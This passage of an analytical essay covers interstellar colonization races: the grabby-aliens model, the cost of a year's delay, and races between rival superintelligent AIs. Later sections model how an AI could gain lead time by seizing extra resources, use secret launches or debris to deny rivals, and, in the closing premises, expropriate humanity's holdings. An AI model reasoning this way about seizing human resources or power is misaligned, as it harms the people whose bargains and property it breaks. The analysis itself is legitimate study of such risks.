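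Independent powers could try to do this without a government. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya in Turkey set up a system in the 1970s to prevent overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one place a day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules themselves, since anyone who took another boat's place would meet that boat there the same morning. Colonists could also draw lots for galaxies, but enforcement would be much harder because a probe that breaks an agreement may not be discovered for millions of years.

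Economists call this a commitment problem, since neither party can prove that it will keep its word. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, suggests that advanced AI might help. Two countries could verifiably build a treaty into their automated armies, or create a "treaty bot", a third-party AI that enforces it. Such an agreement might last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

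This could answer Hanson's objection that police would always arrive too late. If every probe carries an AI that will not land at a star assigned to someone else, nobody has to chase the colonists. All parties would have to inspect the probes before launch, and each would have to trust that the others had no secret launch sites. A fast launch should at least be hard to hide, because accelerating the five-kilogram probe from *Eternity in six hours* to 99% of light speed takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in a day and a half. A cheater could hide a slower launch more easily, but others might then have time to overtake the probe.

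Locusts would not sign such a treaty, or would sign it only to gain time. The other parties would have to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or keep them too weak to matter. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but he finds the power this would require frightening. An authority that can stop every unapproved launch could also end experiments, dissent and new ways of living. If defence is easy, the other parties might accept some risk from locusts rather than create an authority that strong.

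An agreement may also be needed sooner than the distances suggest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. A country or company that gets ahead could then put large solar farms in space, where property law is still unclear, and others might find it hard to remove them. The paper recommends starting now on a legal framework for claims to resources beyond Earth. It also argues that agreements to share power may be feasible only before AI progress speeds up. Parties have a reason to accept fair shares while they don't know which of them will be ahead, but they lose it once one has a clear lead.

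Any such agreement would cover only the parties who made it. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that the same problems will return whenever civilizations from different planets meet. Even if everyone on Earth agreed to expand slowly, they might still lose galaxies to aliens outside the agreement.

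## Alien rivals and the cost of a year's delay

How much a slow start would lose to aliens depends on how soon the two sides would meet. Nobody has detected aliens, so estimates have to start from the facts that humanity exists at this date and that the sky around it looks untouched. The best-known estimate comes from the grabby-aliens model, which Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson describe in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*.

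A grabby civilization expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds, and stops only where it meets another. It doesn't die out unless another displaces it, and no new grabby civilization can start inside its territory. Hanson and his co-authors call such aliens "loud" and all others "quiet". Quiet aliens may be far more common, but if they stay at home, they don't take galaxies from others.

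The model assumes, but does not derive, that all grabby civilizations expand at the same speed. The paper's reasons are that space looks much the same everywhere on large scales and that competition pushes expanders to go faster. The dust and heat limits described earlier would also apply to everyone. But some civilizations might be slower, for example because they stop sooner to build or never work out the best design.

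### The three parameters

In any region about the size of a galaxy, the chance that a grabby civilization has started by time $t$ after the Big Bang is

$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n,$$

as long as nobody else has taken the region first. The power $n$ determines how steeply the chance rises with time, and $k$ determines how common these civilizations are overall. The third parameter is their speed.

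The exponent comes from the idea of hard steps. Evolution from dead matter to advanced life may require several steps that each usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. A planet's chance of completing $n$ hard steps is proportional to the available time raised to the power $n$, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

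On the few planets that succeed, the hard steps take about equally long on average, even if some are much harder than others, so we can roughly estimate their number from Earth's history. Earth has about 5.4 billion years in which complex life could arise. With $e$ hard steps, the average gap should be $5.4/(e+1)$ billion years, counting the gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests roughly four steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests twelve or thirteen. The paper uses a power of 6 as its middle estimate and treats 3 to 12 as plausible.

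To estimate $k$, the paper treats our date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start. The method works even if our descendants never expand, as long as our place and time are typical of those where expansion could begin. It estimates the rate at which grabby civilizations appear to within about a factor of two.

The paper estimates their speed from the fact that we see no alien civilizations in the sky. If a civilization a billion light-years away expanded at 10% of light speed, people on Earth could watch it grow for nine billion years before it arrived. At 90% of light speed, its probes would arrive only 111 million years after the first light from its expansion. (These figures ignore the expansion of space.) Slow civilizations should therefore fill large parts of the sky, while fast ones are usually either still invisible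 or already here. The paper finds speeds below about a third of light speed very hard to reconcile with what we see, and concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half of light speed.

### Why our early arrival counts as evidence

The hard steps make humanity look surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. Most advanced life should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars.

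If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, our date is within the earliest 1% for any power the paper considers plausible. Even if none stays habitable for more than ten billion years, our date is still within about the earliest 11% for a power of 6.

Grabby civilizations would explain this by imposing a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space, so any civilization that sees an untouched sky must have appeared before then, even if conditions for life would have been much better later.

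The main alternative explanation is that planets around small stars are rarely habitable. They may always keep the same side facing their star, be hit by flares, or lose their atmospheres. The paper replies that these problems rule out advanced life only if it has to develop much as it did on Earth, and that most of them hardly matter on worlds covered by oceans. That is a fair reply, but nobody knows whether an ocean world can produce a civilization that builds probes. If small stars are almost useless for advanced life, humanity's early arrival is much less surprising and provides little evidence of a deadline. The nearest grabby civilization could then be much farther away than the model suggests.

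### How much aliens may already hold

With these three estimates, the model implies that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they could meet another such civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The paper gives more detailed results for two cases. With a power of 6 and expansion at half of light speed, a quarter of grabby civilizations meet their first rival within 490 million years of starting, and three quarters within 2.2 billion. With a power of 12 and expansion at three quarters of light speed, the corresponding times are 190 million and 880 million years. Only 1% of civilizations meet a rival within 19 million years in the first case, or within 6 million in the second.

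The assumed speed doesn't affect these meeting times. If everyone expanded half as fast, civilizations in the model would be half as far apart and would meet on the same dates. The times differ between the two cases because a higher power bunches the starting dates together, so rivals are closer when a civilization sets out.

### Two models with Hanson's name on them

The grabby-aliens model assumes that civilizations expand at a steady speed and predicts where and when they would meet. It does not cover whether they burn most of what they take or keep it for later. In Hanson's separate 1998 argument, selection for speed shapes what frontier colonists do.

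The two models also explain the empty sky differently. In the 1998 model, a colonization wave may already have passed through here, whereas in the grabby-aliens model the aliens have not arrived yet, and we would notice if they had. Evidence for grabby aliens is therefore not evidence for commons-burning locusts. The loss from delay depends only on who arrives first, so it would be the same even if every alien civilization were as careful with its galaxies as Shulman's Eudaimonians.

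### What one year's delay loses

The delay cost is the share of everything an agent could eventually obtain that it loses by starting one year later. The calculation below is simplified and does not come from the grabby-aliens paper.

Suppose rivals surround a civilization on all sides, everyone expands at speed $v$, and the civilization would meet its rivals $T$ years after it starts. It then holds a sphere with a radius of $vT$. If it starts one year later, its rivals use that year to come closer by the distance they cover in a year. The two sides then close the remaining gap at equal speed, so the border ends up nearer by half that distance, $v/2$. The share of the radius lost is $1/(2T)$. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so for small changes the share of the volume lost is three times as large:

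$$\text{delay cost} \approx 3 \times \frac{v/2}{vT} = \frac{3}{2T}.$$

If $T$ is one billion years, a year's delay reduces the final volume by 1.5 parts per billion. The reduction is 7.5 parts per billion if $T$ is 200 million years, and 0.75 parts per billion if $T$ is two billion years. Even a million-year delay would reduce the final volume by only about 0.15% if $T$ is one billion years.

The speed cancels out. A slower race has nearer borders, but a year's delay also moves them by less. The rivals needn't have started at the same time either, because $T$ counts from the civilization's own launch. If the rivals expand at a different speed $u$, the cost becomes

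$$\frac{3u}{(u+v)T}.$$

This is never more than twice the simple figure, however slow the late starter is. The formula ignores the expansion of space, which changes the result by only a few per cent if the rivals meet within a billion years. It also assumes that borders stay where they form, so it leaves out galaxies captured in later wars.

The grabby-aliens paper gives the time until a civilization meets its first rival, while the formula assumes rivals at the same distance in every direction. Using the paper's times for $T$ therefore tends to overstate the loss from delay. Suppose a civilization meets a rival after 200 million years in a tenth of the sky and after a billion years everywhere else. A year's delay then shrinks its territory by about 1.5 billionths, almost the same fraction as if the near rival weren't there, because nearly all its territory lies in the other directions.

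The paper's estimate of how many galaxies each civilization ends up with provides a separate check on the formula. At the galaxy density the paper uses, 100,000 galaxies fill a sphere about 230 million light-years in radius, and 30 million fill one about 1.5 billion light-years in radius. If expansion is close to light speed, a civilization that delays a year loses between 1 and 6.6 billionths of such a territory. At half light speed, it loses half as much. These figures agree with the formula to within a small factor.

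A year's delay would usually lose no galaxies, because the border moves by half a light-year at most and galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart. A civilization that expects to hold ten million galaxies, and loses 1.5 billionths of them for each year it waits, would lose about one galaxy every 67 years.

A civilization suffers the full loss from delay only if its probes are not getting faster, since a faster probe launched later can arrive just as soon.

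### The loss if nobody else is there

Even in a universe without aliens, waiting would put more galaxies out of reach, because the expansion of space is accelerating. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, a sphere containing less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the same boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, so light from galaxies there reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this boundary.

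The radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light-year a year, and about three galaxies slip out of reach. The share of the volume lost each year is therefore

$$\frac{3}{16.5\text{ billion}} \approx 0.18\text{ billionths},$$

or one part in 5.5 billion. Slower probes lose the same share if they refuel along the way to keep up their speed. At half of light speed they can reach half as far, and the limit moves in by half a light-year a year.

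In an earlier book, *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. He argues that this relative loss is what matters, and that it is too small to justify a desperate rush, even though whole galaxies move out of reach every year.

| Situation | Share lost by starting one year later | One part in |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals on all sides after 200 million years | 7.5 billionths | 130 million |
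| Rivals on all sides after 1 billion years | 1.5 billionths | 670 million |
| Rivals on all sides after 2 billion years | 0.75 billionths | 1.3 billion |
| No aliens, only the expansion of space | 0.18 billionths | 5.5 billion |

A year's delay loses about eight times as much with rivals a billion years away as it would in an empty universe, and about 41 times as much with rivals 200 million years away. In every case, the fraction lost per year is smaller than the yearly hazard of one in a hundred million that hardly changed the value of the bargain in the first section.

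A civilization loses slightly less by delaying if it has very distant rivals than if it has none. If both sides expand at close to light speed, this is true when the border between them is more than about eight billion light-years away. Without rivals, the expansion of space reduces the radius a civilization can reach by a full light-year for each year of delay, whereas a rival reduces it by only half a light-year because both sides are moving toward the border. The civilization still ends up with less in total than it would without rivals.

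Ord's limits depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, though he notes that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the acceleration stopped for good, galaxies might no longer move permanently out of reach, and the baseline cost of delay could be close to zero.

### When rivals are too far apart to compete

If civilizations are sparse enough, the accelerating expansion of the universe separates them before they can meet. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg says this happens when their density falls below $(4\pi/3)/d^3$, where $d$ is the radius of the reachable universe. But that density would put about 17 civilizations inside each reachable sphere, so the factor of $4\pi/3$ seems to be inverted.

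A stricter test requires the nearest rival to have started more than $2d$ away (about 33 billion light-years), so that even two expansions at nearly light speed could never meet. A sphere of that radius contains about 300 billion galaxies at the density used in the grabby-aliens paper, so rivals would have to be rarer than about one per 300 billion galaxies. The paper's estimate is one per 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, which is at least 10,000 times as common.

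Sandberg also considers where a civilization should send its probes first. If it knows how common its rivals are, it should concentrate on galaxies at about the typical distance between civilizations, because there is relatively little to claim much closer and others will probably have taken anything much farther away. If it has no idea how common they are, it should spread its efforts across a wide range of distances, with somewhat less priority for the farthest ones. Only probes bound for the borders need to leave early to beat aliens, so a civilization could delay settling nearby galaxies without losing them to outsiders.

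### Reasoning from our own existence

Any estimate of $T$ depends on what we can infer from the fact that we exist now, in a region nobody has taken, and philosophers disagree about how to make that inference. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random draw from civilizations like ours, so we favour theories that make us typical. Under the self-indication assumption, we favour theories on which more civilizations in exactly our situation exist. Suppose one theory predicts ten civilizations like ours, another predicts a thousand, and we would be equally typical on both. The self-sampling assumption then gives us no reason to prefer either theory, but the self-indication assumption favours the second by a hundred to one.

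The physicist S. Jay Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, applies the self-indication assumption to aliens that expand at a constant speed. The assumption favors a high rate of appearance, because that would produce more civilizations like ours, but if the rate were too high, aliens would have overrun our galaxy by now. Together, these considerations narrow the rate to a range of about three orders of magnitude, even if we start out far more uncertain.

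Olson finds a chance of $1-v^3$ that at least one expanding civilization is visible from Earth, and an expected number of visible ones of $1/v^3-1$, where $v$ is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. At half of light speed, the chance is 87.5% and the expected number is seven. At 90% of light speed, the chance falls to 27%.

Olson doesn't calculate the loss from delay, but the formulas allow a rough estimate. They imply that expanding civilizations already hold half of the universe on average, however fast they expand, which is close to the grabby-aliens estimate. If we also assume that they have appeared at a steady rate for the past six billion years, which reproduces Olson's totals, we would have an even chance of meeting the first one within about 0.6 billion years. If a perfect search of the sky found none, that time would rise to 0.7 billion years for expansion at 90% of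 light speed and about 2 billion for expansion at half of light speed. The loss from delay would be between about 0.7 and 2.7 billionths a year.

Under the self-sampling assumption, aliens are usually rarer. Olson says this assumption gives similar odds of seeing aliens only if humanity arrived between one and two standard deviations later than the average civilization. If we are more typical than that, $T$ is longer and we lose less by delaying. The expansion of space sets a minimum loss, so switching to the self-sampling assumption could reduce the loss by a factor of ten or so, but not a thousand.

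Olson considers the self-indication assumption the weakest part of the analysis because it draws so much information from so little evidence. In one thought experiment, it leads a "presumptuous philosopher" to keep betting that the universe is full of life even as experimental evidence against this accumulates.

The assumption also affects how fast we should expect aliens to expand. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, show that it divides the prior probability of each speed by $v^3$. Someone who began with equal confidence in top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed should become 99.9% confident in the slower one, since slow expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours. But if the top speed is 10% of light speed, we should also expect to see about a thousand expanding civilizations. A perfect search that found none would exactly cancel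 the shift toward the slower speed. Olson and Ord leave open how close today's surveys come to a perfect search. The loss from delay doesn't depend on speed once $T$ is fixed, so this dispute affects how much space there is to win more than it affects the case for haste.

Olson and Ord also find that the self-indication assumption lowers the probability that a civilization like ours ever expands. They argue that this raises our estimate of every independent risk that all such civilizations face, which is a reason for caution. If $T$ is a billion years, a founder gains by waiting a year whenever the extra preparation reduces its chance of total failure by more than about 1.5 parts in a billion. That reduction seems easy to achieve before launching an untested expansion that nobody can call back.

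Tristan Cook replicated and extended the grabby-aliens model for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022, in work cited by *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). Using a different rule for reasoning from our existence can change the loss from a year's delay in such a model only by changing how likely we are to meet rivals, and when. Under a rule that gives a 50% chance to meeting rivals after a billion years and a 50% chance to an empty universe, the expected loss is about 0.8 billionths.

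### If expansion is hard to see

All these estimates assume that we could recognize an expanding civilization, or at least notice if we were inside one. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev (2026) argues that advanced civilizations would probably expand inconspicuously. Once AI systems can run industry beyond the home planet, a civilization can use modest resources to send small probes to other stars as backups, archives and observatories. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1% of light speed takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, and probes that fast could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years. The probes would use few local resources, stay dormant for long periods and rarely communicate.

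Ivliev concludes that an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence against expansion than the grabby-aliens model assumes. The grabby-aliens paper also considers aliens who alter their territory only subtly. If we would still notice being inside that territory, our current date remains evidence of how common they are. We lose only the estimate of their speed, which doesn't affect the cost of delay. Astronomers could then look for faint circular borders in the sky.

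The effect is greater if we could be inside alien territory without noticing. We could then no longer infer from our own date that we arrived before a deadline, and an expanding civilization could be much closer than the model suggests. The loss from a year's delay would be 150 billionths if we would meet rivals on all sides within ten million years, and 1.5 millionths if we would meet them within one million.

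But Ivliev's aliens may not be rivals. A civilization that leaves a small archive in each star system hasn't necessarily claimed the star, and it may not object if someone else uses it. If such aliens leave nearly everything for others, the loss from a year's delay falls back toward the 0.18 billionths from the expansion of space. Ivliev doesn't expect a hidden frontier nearby either. Ivliev argues that if an old civilization with this technology had existed within reach of us, we should expect to find its probes here or around nearby stars. Since nobody has found any, Ivliev thinks the best explanation is that no such civilization arose in the part of the Galaxy from which it could have reached us. This argument is mainly about our own galaxy, so it provides little evidence about rivals a billion light-years away.

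Hidden aliens could therefore make haste thousands of times more valuable than the grabby-aliens model implies, and a year's delay would still lose a civilization only a tiny share of its final volume. The delay would reduce that volume by 1% only if the civilization met rivals on all sides within 150 years.

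## Rival AIs starting from the same solar system

Distant aliens can compete only for galaxies near the border between the two civilizations, so a civilization that delays a year loses only a few billionths of its territory. A rival AI in the same solar system can compete for every galaxy, because both sides start the same distance from each one. If both sides' probes fly at the same speed, the side that launches a day earlier arrives everywhere a day earlier. If no probe fails and the first to land keeps the star, that side gets the whole reachable universe.

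A real race would involve more luck, and a side that expected to lose could change its targets or route, so a small lead might be worth much less.

### When the richer side wins everything

*Space races* considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time with equally good technology but different amounts of resources. The richer group can match each of its rival's probes with one of the same mass and use its remaining resources to make its own probes faster, so it arrives first at every target.

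Suppose the richer side has 60 units of mass and the poorer side has 40. Each turns 20 units into probes and burns the rest to launch them. By the launch formula given earlier, the richer side's probes fly at 94% of light speed and the poorer side's at 87%. The richer side therefore arrives 94 years sooner at a destination 1,000 light-years away. Even if it had only 41 units to the poorer side's 40, it would arrive nine years sooner.

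The poorer side can do better by giving up some targets. If it sends half as many probes, it has 10 units of probes and 30 units of energy, and its probes reach 97% of light speed. They would beat the richer side's probes to half of the targets.

The richer side can prevent this if it knows which half of the targets its rival has chosen. It puts slightly more than 40 units into those targets and the remaining 20 into the others, where probes at just under 87% of light speed are fast enough because they have no competition. If it doesn't know, it has to match the rival's faster probes at every target, which takes 80 units. Against a rival that secretly picks a tenth of the targets, it would need ten times the rival's resources. Sandberg concludes that hidden information and randomized strategies will be important in such races.

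The poorer side may also prefer to launch early and in secret, because the richer side wins if both wait until their technology is mature.

All of this assumes that more resources still make probes faster. Once both sides' probes fly at top speed, each launch has only some chance of beating the rival's. *Space races* gives the chance of winning as the ratio of the two sides' resources, which makes sense if we read it as odds. At 60 to 40, the richer side would win 60% of the contested targets. A group may then launch probes that will probably fail. The richer side can even force its rival to rely on such gambles, while using its own spare resources to settle safer targets.

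### Gathering resources before the long trip

A side with fewer resources could also gather more before it sets out for distant targets. In an example from *Space races*, two groups want to reach a destination 200 light-years away. The first has 80% of the solar system's resources, flies straight there at 83% of light speed, and arrives after 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years.

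Instead, the second group spreads through nearby space, takes the resources it finds and uses them to launch much faster probes. Each cubic light-year contains 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources, and the volume the group has reached grows with the cube of the time it spends gathering. Sandberg's formula gives the following results. (Total times are rounded down to whole years.)

| Years spent gathering | Solar systems' worth gathered | Speed of the long trip (light = 1) | Total time in years |
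|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 301 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 239 |
| 12.5 | 5.5 | 0.99 | 214 |
| 20 | 23 | 0.999 | 220 |
| 40 | 181 | almost 1 | 240 |

The second group wins if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years, and does best at about 12. Its probes are too slow if it gathers for less than 7 years, and after more than 40 it can't win at any speed, because light takes 200 years to cover the distance.

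The example favors the second group in two ways. It assumes resources are spread evenly through space, but the nearest star system is 4.3 light-years away, so a group travelling at 55% of light speed would find no new star for almost eight years. It also assumes the group can use what it finds immediately. Sandberg notes that a long delay before it can do so could defeat the strategy, and cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years. That delay would use up the whole margin over 200 light-years, but would hardly matter over two million, because going from 83% of light speed to nearly 100% saves about 400,000 years over that distance.

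The first group also makes what Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. It has faster probes, so it could have claimed the same nearby resources before its rival and then launched for the distant target. If neither side makes this mistake, both will first compete for the closest resources, which are in the solar system.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* makes this argument with two imaginary actors. An "interstellar conqueror" leaves at once for Alpha Centauri, while a "Sun stealer" stays and builds a Dyson swarm. The Sun stealer can soon launch probes to thousands of stars, and might block the lasers that the conqueror needs to speed up or brake. The author guesses that competition on Earth determines about 70% of the long-term future and competition for the Sun's energy about 30%, leaving almost nothing to the interstellar stage.

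### How a race can consume the prize

Economists have studied similar races for unclaimed land. If the first person to occupy a plot becomes its owner, people may move there before the land is worth using. The survey *Original Assignment of Private Property* lists many economists who criticize this rule as inefficient, including Anderson and Hill (1990) in *The Race for Property Rights*.

Suppose a plot will be worth 100 once a railway arrives, and until then anyone living there loses 10 a year. If the government sold the plot on the day the railway opened, nobody would lose anything by waiting. But if the plot goes to whoever settles it first, one settler will plan to arrive a year early, another two years early, and so on. With enough identical settlers, the winner arrives ten years early and loses 100 to gain 100 (ignoring interest), so the race uses up the plot's whole value.

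The result depends on the settlers being identical. A settler who loses only 5 a year by living there can arrive just over ten years early, before any of the others would find it worthwhile, and still keep nearly half the value. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* describes how early models of open access assumed identical users and predicted that they would waste all the value, while later theory and observation found that some of it survives. Two rival AIs with very different abilities might therefore waste much less than two equal ones.

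How long a race lasts also depends on what the winner gets. A star that is easy to defend is more like a settler's plot of land than a skipper's catch. A settler who can hold the plot securely also owns its future harvests, so the race ends once someone has claimed the land, while a skipper who catches a fish owns only that fish and has to race again for the next one.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study how the fear of coming second leads firms to adopt a new technology earlier. The same reasoning applies to two AIs deciding when to start a large project in space. Suppose the best time to go first is year 10, when the first AI would get 100 units of value and the second would get 40. The second AI would rather start in year 9 and get 95, so the first would rather start in year 8. The start keeps moving earlier until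 going first is worth only 40. Neither AI then minds coming second, and both end up with 40.

This model has two players who can see and respond to each other's moves. Fudenberg and Tirole show that gains are not generally equal when there are more players. They also find that both players can wait if going first brings little extra. For example, if both AIs would get 110 by starting together in year 15, neither gains by starting earlier for 100, as long as each expects the other to wait. If starting together is worth only 90, one of them will start earlier.

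If the second AI gets nothing, rival AIs keep starting earlier to avoid coming second, until going first is also worth nothing. As in the land race, the competition consumes the whole prize. A race between probes may stop short of this because an AI gains nothing by launching so early that faster probes overtake its own. But the fear of coming second can still make AIs start racing earlier for material in the solar system.

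Uncertainty can also make waiting more attractive. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms investing repeatedly in a market that grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, both wait and invest together at the date that is best for society. Rival AIs might likewise wait while they are unsure which designs will work, although a firm that waits doesn't usually risk losing its whole market forever, as an AI might.

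Even a tiny lead can end a race before anyone wastes much. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues find in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes make its rivals give up, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader.

If the richer AI will win every target and both AIs can see this, the poorer one has little reason to compete, and the richer one no longer has to hurry. The race stays intense if the poorer AI might be hiding something, such as a launch or a store of material. Openness could therefore make a leading AI more patient, even if it also guarantees that the other AI loses.

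### Turning extra resources into lead time

An AI in a close race may want to know how much time it would gain by taking some extra resources today. Suppose it grows at a continuous rate $g$ and adds a fraction $\phi$ to what it holds. Without the addition, it would have needed a time $\tau$ to grow to the same size, where

$$e^{g\tau} = 1+\phi, \qquad \tau = \frac{\ln(1+\phi)}{g}.$$

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that physical capital might double about once a year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Yearly doubling corresponds to a growth rate of $g = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. An AI that adds 1% to its holdings then gains a lead time of $0.00995/0.693$ years, or about 5 days.

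| Extra resources | Lead time if holdings double every month | Every year | Every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 hour | 13 hours | 8 days |
| 1% | 10 hours | 5 days | 79 days |
| 10% | 4 days | 50 days | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 month | 1 year | 15 years |

The faster an AI grows, the less time it gains from the same amount of added resources, because it would soon have built that much anyway. The formula also assumes that the AI can use the new resources immediately and as productively as the old ones. If converting the seized resources takes a week, a five-day lead becomes a two-day delay, unless the rest of the AI's industry can keep growing in the meantime.

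### Whether an early lead would last

If two AIs follow the same path of growth, the one behind reaches every size five days after the one ahead, but the percentage gap in their resources can change. If resources double every year, the leader always has 1% more. The gap rises above 1% if growth speeds up and falls below 1% if it slows down.

Forethought argues that growth could keep speeding up after AGI, because an economy could use its output to build more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and two economies start with 60% and 40% of the total. If the larger one grows by 1% in the first year, it has 67% of the total after 50 years, 86% after 90 years and 98% after 99 years. The smaller economy stays exactly 50 years behind.

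Trade and copying could prevent this. Two economies that trade freely grow more like a single one, and the side that is behind can copy technology that the leader had to invent. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* describes copying as the more serious objection, and says a leading country would need a large, coordinated effort to stop it. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so if the leader progresses at 100 times the normal speed, its secrets won't leak 100 times faster. This is a good reply if humans do the copying, but a rival AI might copy much faster than humans can.

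*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models when an early lead in AGI fades and when it grows. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and the model tracks the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware over 20 years. Across thousands of simulations, either copying and other equalizing forces close the gaps, or the leader's advantages reinforce one another until it dominates.

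One of the most uncertain numbers in the model is how fast a gap in technology shrinks or grows by itself. Sytsma allows anything from shrinking at 30% a year to growing at 50%. If nothing else affected the gap, a 10% lead shrinking at 25% a year would halve in less than three years, while the same lead growing at 10% a year would make the leader twice as advanced as its rival after 20 years. A leader can pull away even when its technology is easy to copy, if it learns enough from using its AI widely and reinvests its earnings in more hardware. Sytsma finds that a rival can do much more to prevent this while the gap is still small.

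Sytsma's model covers competing economies in general, not the race for space. In space, a rival that copies the leader's designs doesn't get the asteroids and orbits the leader has already taken. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. Forethought gives the example of a country that briefly has 90% of world output. Others would catch up once technology reached its limits, but if the country had claimed 90% of the solar system by then, its advantage would be permanent.

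It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the solar system. If countries claim territory in proportion to their existing strength, going into space preserves a lead without enlarging it. A small lead becomes decisive only if the first to arrive can keep others out.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a first mover could probably stay ahead of later rivals. In its example, the first mover's Dyson swarm grows to about 80 times its initial area after four years and 150 times after five. If the first mover spent $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need to spend $40 billion to match it. The first mover could also shade everyone else's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun, though heat would limit how close they could go.

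The commenter who called a one-year gap decisive doubts that such a gap would arise, since every side with the technology would start growing as soon as it could. The post's author answers that a weaker power might invest heavily in space while stronger ones were still building up industry on Earth. It might also disguise its collectors as part of an asteroid mine, though the author is only about 20% sure that anyone could do this, and not for long. Two AIs watching each other closely would probably have a gap of much less than four years. With yearly doubling, a five-day lead gives only 1% more collectors, and a rival could make up for that by spending 1% more.

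The first mover might instead try to stop others from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that debris now destroys about one in two million spacecraft passing through low Earth orbit on their way out. Even after a severe chain of accidental collisions, about 78% would still get through, so each successful launch would cost at least 28% more. Someone with a self-sustaining base beyond Earth could deliberately release far more debris, but thicker shields might still protect later launches. According to the paper, it would also be difficult to put thousands of tons of debris into orbit quickly or secretly. Debris is therefore an unreliable way to make a small lead permanent, and it would not stop a rival that already had industry in space.

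### Turning lead time into odds

How much five extra days improve an AI's chance of winning depends on how close the race already is and how much luck is involved. A simple way to represent this is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If an AI has a lead of $L$ months, let its chance of winning be

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L/s}}.$$

The scale $s$ measures how much luck affects who wins. If $s$ is six months, an AI with a six-month lead wins 73% of the time. Nobody has measured $s$ for a race between superintelligences, so the figures below are illustrative.

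| Existing lead | Chance of winning | Gain from 5 more days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 6 months | 73% | 0.56 points |
| 1 year | 88% | 0.30 points |
| 2 years | 98% | 0.05 points |
| 3 years | 99.8% | 0.007 points |

Gaining five days adds about as many percentage points for an AI that is behind as for one that is ahead by the same amount. It therefore adds about fourteen times as many in a tied race as in one where either AI is two years ahead.

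When luck plays a smaller part, a small lead matters more in a close race and less in an uneven one. If $s$ is one month, five days add about 4.3 points at a tie, but only about a ten-thousandth of a point when one side is a year ahead. If $s$ is five years, they add less than 0.1 points even at a tie. With no luck at all, five days can change the outcome only if the race is tied or the existing lead is shorter than five days.

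If ten equal AIs compete under the same kind of rule, each has a 10% chance of winning, and five extra days raise that chance by about 0.26 percentage points.

The winner may not take everything. If two equal AIs divide space in proportion to their resources, or win stars in proportion to the number of probes they launch, then adding 1% to one side's holdings raises its share from 50% to 50.25%. This is about a third of the gain from five days in a tied winner-takes-all race, but it shrinks more slowly when one side is ahead. An AI with 90% of the resources would still gain 0.09 percentage points from the same 1% increase.

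These gains are far larger than what a civilization loses to aliens by delaying. A civilization that would meet aliens after a billion years loses about two parts in 100 billion of its territory by starting five days late. In a tied race with a rival AI for everything, the same five days are worth over 300 million times as much.

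## Whether the race makes expropriating humanity pay

Whether a colonization race would lead a superintelligence to break its bargains with people depends on which race it is in. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The superintelligence is in a race for unclaimed space.
2. The race raises the value of resources it holds now, compared with resources it could get later.
3. What humans hold would make it faster.
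4. The extra speed is worth more to it than its bargain with humans.

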